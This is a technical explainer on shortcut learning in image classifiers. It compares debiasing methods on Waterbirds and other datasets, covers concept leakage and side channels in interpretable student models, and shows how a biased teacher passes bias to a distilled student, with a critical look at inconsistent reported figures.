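Without the layer, dependence was between 0.40 and 0.48. A batch of 2,000 is the entire dataset and 1,000 is half of it, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained their Waterbirds networks on batches of 128. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) reports the same weakness at a batch size of 200. It proposes replacing the batch-level formula for β with a penalty-based estimate, and its results stay consistent across batch sizes.

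Removal was also incomplete on real images and videos. Lu and colleagues treated the scene as metadata for a network that recognises human actions in a set of 572,000 video clips. With batches of 256, dependence on the scene fell from 0.307 to 0.182, and mean average precision, a measure of classification quality, fell from 42.4% to 40.3%. They point out that the scene may provide real information about the action, so some of that loss may come from removing useful features. On face photographs, with skin shade as metadata, the layers raised gender classification accuracy for the darkest shade from 87.6% to 91.0%. Average dependence on shade fell from 0.10 to 0.07, although for men it rose from 0.05 to 0.08.

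### Why linear removal can leave nonlinear traces

The regression fits a straight line to each feature separately, so it can miss background information carried by a combination of features. For example, two features might each be +1 or −1 at random, with the same sign on water and opposite signs on land. Each feature averages zero on both backgrounds, so both slopes are zero and the layer removes nothing. But the product of the features is +1 on water and −1 on land, and later layers of a neural network can approximate this product.

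A cue that works differently in each class causes a similar problem. Suppose a feature equals y on land, and water adds 2 for waterbirds and nothing for landbirds. The regression has only one slope for b, which is 1 with the proportions of the worked example. After the subtraction, water still raises the feature by 1 for waterbirds and now lowers it by 1 for landbirds. A continuous confound such as age can also leave a trace if its relation to the feature is curved.

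Lu and colleagues suggest that a series of normalization layers may gradually remove nonlinear effects. With the pair of features, this could happen once a later stage computes their product as a separate feature. That feature has a linear relation to the background, so the next normalization layer can subtract it. In their synthetic experiment, several layers left clearly less dependence than one only when batches were large. At 200 images per batch, the two were about the same. Anything the network computes after its last normalization layer can still reintroduce a dependence on the background.

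Ghosh and colleagues place the layers between the convolution blocks of a ResNet-50 and use the background concepts they detected as metadata. They report 94.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the retrained teacher. If a linear predictor could not find "forest" in such a teacher's features, that would be good evidence that the linear part of the information had been removed, but much weaker evidence that nonlinear combinations of features no longer carry it.

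### Group DRO puts more weight on whichever group does worst

Group DRO leaves the architecture alone and changes what the training rewards. Its objective, the highest average loss of any group, is awkward to optimise directly because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues rewrite it with a weight q_g for each group, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1:

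min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g. For fixed θ, the maximum puts all the weight on the worst group, so this is the same objective as before. Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network. Each step picks a group at random and draws an example from it. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network on the example, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

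Suppose, with invented numbers, that four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, η is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and at 0 for the other groups. After ten draws from waterbirds on land, that group's weight is 0.71. In actual training, the group's loss falls as the network improves on it, and the other groups' weights can catch up. Sagawa and colleagues found that this gradual adjustment was more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the group with the worst average loss at each step.

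The objective alone is not enough. Once a large network has fitted every training image, the loss in every group is close to zero and the weights have nothing to act on. Group DRO therefore needs something that prevents a perfect fit, such as a strong penalty on large weights or a very short training run. These are the worst-group accuracies on the Waterbirds test set:

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
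|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, group DRO and ERM both scored 41.1% after standard training. With the strong penalty, group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM scored 37.8%.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tune. At C = 2, the best value on their validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose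 from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler method samples training examples equally often from every group, without adjusting the weights during training. With tuned settings, it came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction, its worst-group accuracy was only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. Weighting the groups equally doesn't equalize their losses, because some groups are harder to learn than others.

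The group labels don't have to be exactly right. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than the 86.7% achieved using gender but far above ERM's accuracy.

The objective only requires a low loss in every group, so the network can still encode the background if it gives it little weight in the final decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* cites a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from group DRO. If so, much of group DRO's benefit may come from how the network uses its features rather than from which features it has.

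### Retraining only the last layer

In that paper, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson consider whether a biased network has already learned what it needs. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested it on the usual test images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on grey. A network trained without any bias-conflicting images scored 38.4% on the usual images and 94.0% on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds well, but the backgrounds outweighed them. The score for a full image was approximately the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

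The remedy is deep feature reweighting, which first trains the network normally, without any group labels. It then discards the final layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally large. The background doesn't predict the label in that set, so using it wouldn't improve the regression's fit.

The worked example shows when this can succeed. Suppose the network has the mixed feature 2b + y and a second feature equal to b. A new final layer can subtract twice the second feature from the first to get y. If 2b + y were the only feature, no single threshold could separate the two classes, because landbirds have the values 0 and 2 and waterbirds have the values 1 and 3.

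On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new weights on about 500 balanced images from the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%, while average accuracy, weighted to match the skewed training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The network has 2,048 features, far more than the number of images, so they used a penalty that sets many of the new weights to zero. They also averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. It was 90.2% when they replaced the validation images with a balanced subset of the original training images, which can include at most 56 per group.

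Retraining more of the network on the balanced images lowered worst-group accuracy. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%, presumably because there were too few images to learn from.

These results depend heavily on pretraining. All the figures so far, apart from the 35.6%, come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Without pretraining, deep feature reweighting reached only 53.9% in the worst group on Waterbirds. With an ImageNet-pretrained network and only the final layer trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. On CelebA, which is much larger, the method worked well without pretraining, reaching 85.0%.

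A new last layer also can't supply features the network lacks or represents weakly. Standard ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a ResNet-50 classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases. Last-layer retraining on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

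Only the balanced set needs group labels, so this method requires far fewer of them than group DRO. The paper mentions a later variant by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that needs no balanced set because it gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss. The feature extractor is unchanged and keeps all of its information about backgrounds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

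### Switching off units in a sparse autoencoder

A method from April 2026 edits the features and keeps the final layer. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, begin from the observation that a single unit in a network often responds to the shortcut and the object at once. Switching off such a unit would lose both. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the features x that enter the final layer, in the hope that its units h separate the two. For M images, the loss is

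L = (1/M) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̂_i‖² + λ · (1/M) Σ_i Σ_j |h_ij|

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the features as x̂. The second, with λ = 0.7, pushes most units towards zero on any given image.

They then take a small set of annotated images and record whether each one contains the shortcut. For every unit, they compute the correlation between its activation and the presence of the shortcut. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, rebuild the features from the rest, and pass these to the original final layer.

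The choice of annotated images matters for the same reason as in the regression example. In the skewed Waterbirds training set, a unit that responded only to waterbirds would correlate strongly with water and might be switched off by mistake. Ahsan and colleagues use equal numbers of images from each group, so the bird and the background are uncorrelated. They also try images from only one class, which also works because the label doesn't vary.

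They tested the method on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured bandages appear in 50% of the benign cases and 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group there is malignant lesions with bandages. This table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of last-layer retraining, for 25 and 200 annotated images per group:

| Task and network | Original | Autoencoder, 25 | Last layer, 25 | Autoencoder, 200 | Last layer, 200 |
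|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The autoencoder is most useful when annotations are scarce. On skin lesions with ResNet-50, it gained 41 points with 25 images per group, while last-layer retraining on the same images did worse than no correction. With 200 images per group, that advantage almost disappeared. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network, the autoencoder did worse than last-layer retraining with either number of images. With 200 per group, it was also far behind ordinary training on a balanced subsample, which got 72.1%.

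The test set has only 100 images per group, so sampling error alone is about four points at these accuracies. The five-point lead on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence, but the 54-point lead on skin lesions is far larger than that error.

ResNet-50 still reached 81.8% accuracy in the worst group with annotations for only one class of bird (the paper is inconsistent about which) and 25 images for each background. Needing annotations for only one class could help in medicine, where examples of a disease with and without an artefact may be hard to collect.

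Ahsan and colleagues also report that accuracy rises sharply as they switch off the first few units, then stays level until more than 70% are off. They interpret this as a stable separation between shortcut and object. It could also mean that many units contribute little to the classification, in which case the plateau is weaker evidence that the remaining units are free of the shortcut. Because the selection relies on ordinary correlation, it can, like the normalization layer, miss units that reveal the background only in combination.

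The edit comes late in the network and leaves the convolutional layers before it unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues' student gets its concepts from the last convolution block of a ResNet teacher, so it would benefit only if it got them from the rebuilt features instead.

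## Does the full procedure work, and what do the student's rules prove?

In 2023 Ghosh and colleagues tested the full procedure on Waterbirds. They used an interpretable student to find the shortcut, removed that shortcut from the network, and distilled the corrected network into a second student. The second student was about equally accurate on waterbirds over land and over water, which is good evidence that it relied less on the background than the original network did. Its rules also contained no background concepts, but this is much weaker evidence because the procedure had already excluded those concepts from the student.

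### The 2023 trial

The researchers built their own version of Waterbirds, with the same kinds of scene as the original, and trained a ResNet-50 on it. The network correctly classified 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of waterbirds on land. They distilled this biased network into a mixture of experts and looked at the rules for individual images. For a waterbird that the network had mistaken for a landbird, the rule included the concept "forest".

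Such a rule can appear only if "forest" is on the list of concepts. The attributes that come with the bird photographs describe features such as leg colour and belly pattern, so someone has to suspect the background and add scenes to the list. A shortcut nobody had thought of, such as a photographer's watermark, could not appear in any rule.

Next, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the network with metadata normalization and refitted the concept predictors to the new features. The validation accuracy of every background concept was now well below the 70% required for use in the student. The experts they distilled from this network classified 89% to 91% of waterbirds correctly in the two settings, and their example rule contains no background concepts.

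The workshop paper by Ghosh and colleagues also gives these overall results:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased network | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Experts only | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Experts plus residual | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The clearest improvement is on waterbirds over land, where accuracy rose from 67% for the biased network to about 90% for the final student. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 96% to about 90%, so the gap between backgrounds narrowed partly because the student did worse over water. If the test set has the standard 642 waterbirds on each background, sampling error alone could explain the remaining two-point gap.

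The trial doesn't show how much the debiased teacher's answers helped narrow the gap. The final student differs from the biased network in its features, its concepts and its training targets, and any of these could be responsible. One could isolate the effect of the teacher's answers by training the same experts on the same debiased features with only the hard labels. It would also help to know how the first student, distilled from the biased network, did on each group. Neither paper reports these comparisons.

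### Figures that cannot all be right

The two students' average accuracies are lower than their worst-group accuracies, which is impossible if both are measured on the same images. If the worst group has an accuracy of 93.7%, any weighted average of the groups must be at least 93.7%, so reweighting them to match the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, can't explain an average of 91.0%. The images that the experts skip can't explain it either, because the experts plus the residual classify every image and their average is also below their worst-group accuracy.

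The waterbird accuracies of 89% to 91% also contradict the worst-group figures of 92.1% and 93.7%, since the worst group can't have a higher accuracy than any other group. The two averages fit the waterbird figures well, so the error is more likely in the worst-group column. That column may report one fixed group, which would have to be landbirds, instead of whichever group does worst. The two columns could also come from different sets of images.

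This affects Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that their student beats the other shortcut-removal methods in worst-group accuracy. The best of those methods in their table is group DRO, at 90.6%. The student would beat it at 92.1% or 93.7%, but not at 89% or less.

The debiased network's own figures are possible, though they imply that it was almost equally accurate in every group. They are also hard to compare with those of other methods, because a metadata normalization layer needs the background of each new image, and neither paper explains how the network got this for the test images. If the researchers supplied the true backgrounds, the network had information that group DRO doesn't use at test time. The researchers also list training settings for the other datasets but not for Waterbirds. The missing batch size matters because, in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the layer removed much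 less of the confound when batches were small.

### Did the other methods run on the same data?

The table in the workshop paper includes 12 other training methods, but Ghosh and colleagues probably didn't rerun most of them. For eight of the 12, the average and worst-group accuracies are identical, to the decimal, to those in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), which introduced a training method called LISA. Group DRO, for example, has 91.8% average and 90.6% worst-group accuracy in both papers. Retraining the networks would be very unlikely to reproduce all 16 figures exactly.

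The figures for ordinary training, 97.0% and 63.7%, are older still and match those of Sagawa and colleagues. They differ from the 67% that Ghosh and colleagues' own biased network got on waterbirds over land. Of the other four methods, two are missing from the LISA paper's table and two have different figures there. For instance, weighting rare groups more heavily gives a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% in the LISA paper and 76.2% in the workshop paper.

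Copying published results is normal when everyone uses the same data, but the new results here come from a version of Waterbirds the researchers made themselves. Neither paper states what share of its training images is bias-conflicting. If the share were 10% instead of the standard 5%, the network would train on twice as many exceptions to the shortcut, and the task would be easier. The ranking in the table is therefore unreliable, even apart from the contradictory averages.

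### Why the new rules had to leave out the background

The verification step tests whether the shortcut has gone by checking the student's rules for background concepts. Their absence adds no evidence beyond the low accuracy of the concept predictors, because the student can only use concepts that pass the 70% threshold, and after the retraining the background concepts failed it. The rules could not have included "forest" even if the teacher still used the shortcut.

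The "forest" in the first student's rules is more informative, because that student could use the concept or ignore it. But it doesn't prove alone that the teacher used forests, since the student could also have learned the concept from the hard labels. These have a weight of 0.1 in the experts' loss in Ghosh and colleagues' settings for bird species, and on skewed data a background rule helps predict them. The teacher is the likely source because it has a 29-point gap between water and land.

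The low accuracy of the background predictors shows only that the background concepts are too unreliable to pass the threshold for use in the student. They may still carry information. With equal numbers of land and water images, for example, a predictor that is right 65% of the time fails the threshold but is better than guessing.

The predictors are also poorly suited to the task. According to the algorithm in the workshop paper, they come from the post-hoc concept bottleneck method, so they are linear and can miss nonlinear traces that metadata normalization may leave. A neural residual could still use those traces.

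A predictor can itself learn a shortcut. On skewed training images, recognising a waterbird is enough to predict a water background about 95% of the time. If the retraining had weakened the background signal without erasing it, a predictor for "water" might rely mostly on the bird. Its accuracy would then fall to about 50% on validation images where birds and backgrounds are independent, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the background information had gone. Fitting and testing the predictors on equal numbers of images from each group avoids this. The papers don't describe how balanced their images were.

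A better verification step would give the student each image's true background as an extra concept, with no threshold. Waterbirds includes this label for every image. If the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on a transfer set with balanced groups, and still put little weight on the background, its rules would be real evidence that the teacher ignored it. The groups must be balanced because on a skewed set the background helps a student match even a perfect teacher.

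### How concept values can carry a hidden background

A student without a "forest" concept can still receive information about the forest through the values of its other concepts, a problem called concept leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrate it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every remaining image. A second network then had to predict whether each digit was odd or even from only the two predicted probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% it would have got by guessing if it had been given the true concept values.

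This works because the first network gives a digit that looks a little like a 4 a slightly higher probability of being a 4 than one that looks nothing like it, so the probability carries information about the digit's shape. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Nobody had trained the concept network to distinguish odd from even numbers, but its outputs contained that information as a side effect, and the second network used it.

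Something similar could happen with birds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor for "webbed feet" gives a duck 0.95 against a water background and 0.85 against a forest. A person would read both values as "has webbed feet", but each expert in Ghosh and colleagues' mixture is a small neural network that takes the numbers as input and could treat them differently. Its rule would then mention only webbed feet, even though its answer depended partly on the background.

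*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a case with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values can't distinguish them. But if the concept network and the classifier train together, the network can learn to make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats and slightly less probable for dogs. The classifier can then tell them apart by comparing the two probabilities. Correctly setting "fur" to 1 for an animal that has fur destroys this hidden signal, so the intervention can make the classification worse.

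Leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of the concepts. The true values of those two concepts predict the label with an AUROC of 0.875. After joint training, the model's predicted values for them reached 0.999. Each concept's predicted values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

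Barring "forest" from a student creates a similar gap if the teacher's answers still depend on the background. An important difference is that Ghosh and colleagues fit the concept predictors before training the experts, so training the experts can't make "webbed feet" or any other concept encode the background. The experts can only use background information that has already leaked into the concepts. According to Havasi and colleagues, training in this order still permits leakage, as the digits example shows. Ghosh and colleagues report no test for leakage in the Waterbirds trial, so it is unknown whether their final student used the background this way.

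They did test whether the most important concepts matter to the student, but on the 200 bird species, the animal photographs and the chest X-rays rather than on Waterbirds. On the bird species, with a vision transformer as the teacher, setting the ten most important concept values to zero reduced the experts' accuracy by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two single interpretable models. This is good evidence that the experts use those values, but it can't show that the values mean only what their names suggest, because setting a value to zero removes the leaked information as well as the information about the named concept.

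The same applies to their completeness score, which measures how much of the teacher's accuracy can be recovered from a set of concepts. On the bird species, the experts scored 0.9 with ten concepts, against 0.75 for a single model. But the calculation passes numerical concept scores through a two-layer neural network, which could also use leaked information, so more leakage might make the concepts look more complete.

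### Reducing and measuring leakage

An obvious remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the student. In the duck example, 0.95 and 0.85 would both become "yes", removing the difference between water and forest. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial images whose concepts carried no information about the class. Classifiers that used the predicted probabilities were highly accurate, which had to be due to leakage. When the concepts were rounded, accuracy fell to around 50%.

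Rounding isn't a complete solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, made by cutting the input space at random, captured more about the digits than one might expect. In bird photographs, long grass might hide the feet, so the predictor would miss webbed feet more often on land than on water, and its errors would still reveal the background after rounding.

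Rounding also lowers accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts and to predictors that treat each concept separately, and so can't learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. Their version predicts the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. It can also learn extra, unnamed concepts from the data, which raise accuracy but may be impossible for a person to interpret.

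Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a direct measurement. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, takes the first ℓ of them, and trains two linear classifiers, one on the true concept values and one on the predicted values. The difference in their F₁ scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, is

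gap_ℓ = F₁(predicted concepts; ℓ) − F₁(true concepts; ℓ)

A positive gap among concepts that should be nearly useless is a sign of leakage.

To test a debiased student, predicting the background from the bird concepts would be more useful than predicting the label. One could use only waterbirds, with equal numbers on land and water. If the dataset assigns backgrounds without regard to the individual bird, the annotated leg colours and belly patterns should predict the background no better than chance. If the predicted concept values do better, they contain information about the background. The test needs only the existing bird annotations and a background label for each image.

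*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues themselves suggest using it as a diagnostic, because a large difference between the usefulness of predicted and true concepts may mean that the list of concepts needs improvement. But when a student's rules are meant to show that a shortcut is gone, leaked background information defeats that purpose.

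### Opaque paths around the concepts

Some models let information reach the final prediction without passing through the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call such a path a side channel. The opaque correction in the post-hoc hybrid bottleneck is an example. A person can understand how the model adds the correction without knowing what it is based on.

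Debot and Marra therefore separate two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow how it combines its inputs, as with a linear layer or a logical rule. It is representation interpretable if those inputs are meaningful to people. They regard a pure concept bottleneck as representation interpretable, but only by assuming that its designers have prevented problems such as leakage. They cite *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), among other work, on this point.

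To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, they replace the channel's content with something that doesn't depend on the image. They then count how often the final answer stays the same:

SIS = share of inputs x for which y(x) = ȳ(x)

Here y is the ordinary answer, ȳ is the answer with the side channel disabled, and SIS stands for Sidechannel Independence Score. A score of 100% means that disabling the channel never changed an answer. (With 1,000 test images, the inequality they use gives a margin of about 4.3 points either way at 95% confidence, although their worked example gives 2.)

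Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts contained all the information needed. A model may therefore use an opaque path just because it is available.

Penalizing the difference between the two answers during training reduced this dependence, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. A linear model that predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person was young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights, many of which had belonged to unnamed side-channel units, to concepts such as grey hair.

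The residual in Ghosh and colleagues' mixture is also opaque, but it handles only the images that no expert takes. It works directly from the network's features, so the 70% threshold doesn't apply to it. If those features still contain any trace of the background, the residual can use it, and no rule will show this.

### Could the residual hide the shortcut?

The procedure stops once the experts cover at least 90% of the images. In the standard Waterbirds training set of 4,795 images, that leaves up to 479 for the residual. Only 240 of the images (5.0%) are bias-conflicting, so the residual could include all of them.

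In the extreme case, the experts would handle 4,316 images, all bias-aligned, and the residual would handle the other 239 bias-aligned images and all 240 exceptions. The experts could then classify all their images correctly from the background alone, perhaps through leaked concept values, and the residual could memorise the rest. Training accuracy would be 100% and coverage would be 90%, yet the readable part of the model would depend completely on the shortcut.

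This is a possibility, not a finding of Ghosh and colleagues. The selectors use only concept values, so they could separate out the exceptions only if those values distinguished them from other images. There is some reason to worry, because the residual receives the images that are hardest for the original network, and for a biased network those include many bias-conflicting ones. Successful debiasing should make these images easier and so reduce the risk.

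The trial's results offer weak evidence against the extreme case. The table gives a coverage of 0.91 next to the experts' average accuracy and 0.87 next to their worst-group accuracy. If the second number is the coverage within the worst group, the experts handled most of that group in testing. The accuracy r of the residual on the remaining images then follows from the totals:

All images: 0.91 × 91.0% + 0.09 × r = 90.2%, so r ≈ 82%

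Worst group: 0.87 × 93.7% + 0.13 × r = 92.1%, so r ≈ 81%

On these figures, the residual does about as well in the worst group as elsewhere. But the figures come from the columns that contradict each other, and an error of half a point in the 90.2% would change r by more than five points. A direct measurement would be much better.

### Better tests of whether the cue is gone

An evaluation should report at least the accuracy for all four groups, along with the coverage in each group and separate results for the teacher, the experts and the residual. Suppose that, out of 100 waterbirds on land, the experts classify 60 and get 57 right, while the residual classifies 40 and gets 24 right. The experts' accuracy is 95%, but the whole model's is only 81%. Reporting only the experts' accuracy would hide a serious problem in the group that debiasing is meant to help.

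Another useful test is to run the experts on the images they passed to the residual. If they fail there mainly when the background conflicts with the bird, their rules probably depend on the background, even if they are accurate on the images they kept. Some failures are expected because the residual images are hard, so the useful comparison is between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images within the residual.

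Group accuracy doesn't measure whether the background changes the model's answer for a given bird, because the images on land and on water show different birds. Swapping the background tests this by showing the model the same bird in both places. Suppose a student classifies 90% of waterbirds correctly on each background. Its group accuracies are the same whichever birds it gets wrong, but if it fails on the same birds both times, the background never changes its answer, whereas if it fails on entirely different birds, the background changes its answer for 20% of the waterbirds.

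Swapping backgrounds is easy with Waterbirds, where every image is a cut-out bird pasted onto a scene. If the network has metadata normalization layers, the tester must change the background value as well as the picture, or the layers will subtract the wrong correction. The test is harder in medicine. A tester can erase a marking from the corner of a scan, but a different scanner may change the contrast and noise of the whole image.

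A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network trained to predict the background from the teacher's features, can find information that a linear concept predictor misses. One example is the earlier pair of features whose signs match only on water.

Probes of either kind need balanced data. For example, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* fitted a logistic regression to predict the background from the outputs of Waterbirds classifiers. Its accuracy was 94.99% for ordinary training and 90.28% for LISA, which the paper takes as a sign that LISA's predictions depend less on the background. But in the standard training set, the bird's class alone predicts the background for 4,555 of 4,795 images, which is also 94.99%. If the probe's data had those proportions, a perfect classifier that ignored backgrounds would get the same score as ordinary training, and LISA's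 lower score could partly reflect more mistakes about the birds.

Even on balanced data, a successful probe shows only that the background information is available, not that the teacher uses it. A swap test on the teacher can settle whether it does. If the teacher's probabilities stay the same when the background changes, its answers are safe to copy in this respect. A student that builds its concepts from the teacher's features could still pick up the background from them, so it needs its own swap test, with the residual included.

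## What does the student inherit from a teacher that is still biased?

If a swap test shows that the teacher still uses the background, the student may inherit some of that dependence. How much it inherits depends on how often the two models disagree, and especially on which images they disagree about.

### A bound on the student's error

Let err_g be a model's error rate in group g, and let d_g be the share of images in that group on which the student and teacher give different answers. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree. So the student's error can't exceed the sum of these two rates:

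err_g(student) ≤ err_g(teacher) + d_g

Exchanging the two models gives a lower limit:

err_g(student) ≥ err_g(teacher) − d_g

Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained Waterbirds network misclassified 36.3% of the images in its worst group. A student that disagrees with it on 5% of that group's images must misclassify between 31.3% and 41.3% of them. So a student with high fidelity to its teacher in a group where the teacher is biased must be biased too.

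Most papers report only overall fidelity F, which averages over the groups. If P(g) is the group's share of the data, then

1 − F = Σ_g P(g) · d_g, and so d_g ≤ (1 − F) / P(g)

With 98% fidelity, the two models disagree on 2% of the data. In a group that makes up 5% of the data, they could disagree on up to 0.02 / 0.05 = 40% of the images. A group that makes up 1.2% of the data is smaller than that 2%, so they could disagree on every image in it.

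A student with 98% fidelity to its teacher can disagree with it on 95 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. Those could include all 56 waterbirds on land and 39 of the 184 landbirds on water. Guaranteeing no more than 10% disagreement on waterbirds on land would require overall fidelity of about 99.9%, or at most five disagreements in the whole training set. The test set is more balanced. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of it, so 98% fidelity on the test set limits disagreement in that group to 18%.

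These are worst cases, but a student that relies on the background comes close to them because it disagrees with a better teacher mainly on bias-conflicting images.

A larger transfer set can reduce d_g, but it doesn't reduce the teacher's own error. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proves a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting smooth functions. In the paper's setting, the teacher has a fixed bias, and the student's inputs come from a different distribution than the teacher's. If the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs, its error stays above a constant, however many samples it gets. The student can avoid this limit if the teacher estimates the student's errors instead of supplying the answers. The framework also allows sparse linear students, which are easier to interpret, but this theorem is about kernel methods.

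### How a shortcut reaches the student

The student inherits bias most directly from the teacher's wrong answers on bias-conflicting images. A large teacher may make few such mistakes on its own training images, because it can memorise the exceptions, but it will make more on new ones. In an invented example, a transfer set has 1,000 new images, of which 50 are bias-conflicting, and the teacher gets 20 of those 50 wrong and everything else right. Because of those mistakes, the rule "water background means waterbird" matches 970 of the teacher's answers, which are the student's training targets, but only 950 of the true labels.

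Soft labels can carry the shortcut even when every answer is correct. Suppose a teacher's log-odds for "waterbird" are

4 · bird + 1.5 · scene

where each variable is +1 for the water type and −1 for the land type. The teacher gives a waterbird a probability of 0.996 on water and 0.92 on land, so it is right both times. A linear student that uses the same two concepts and matches these probabilities must also give the scene a weight of 1.5.

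Suppose the student's concept predictor is less precise than the teacher's features, and gives a half-hidden waterbird in a forest a bird value of only 0.3. The log-odds are 4 · 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the student predicts "landbird". It makes a mistake that the teacher doesn't, even though it copied the teacher's formula exactly. Readable students are especially prone to such mistakes because they often rely on a few imperfect concepts.

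The remaining way for a student to inherit bias is through the teacher's features. Cheng and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this: starting a neural student from its teacher's weights helped debiasing carry over. Leftover bias could presumably carry over in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Distillation can make weak groups weaker

To their knowledge, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, were the first to study systematically whether distillation helps every subgroup. They trained the same network twice, once on hard labels and once with a teacher, and compared the results. In most of their experiments, each class is a subgroup. The table shows how distillation changed accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points:

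| Teacher | Student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The teacher's soft labels had a weight of only 0.2 in these runs. Ten ImageNet classes have only 500 standard validation images in total, so the sampling error on the worst-class accuracies is nearly two points, and no single row is strong evidence. All six changes are negative, which is stronger evidence, although the rows share test images and some models.

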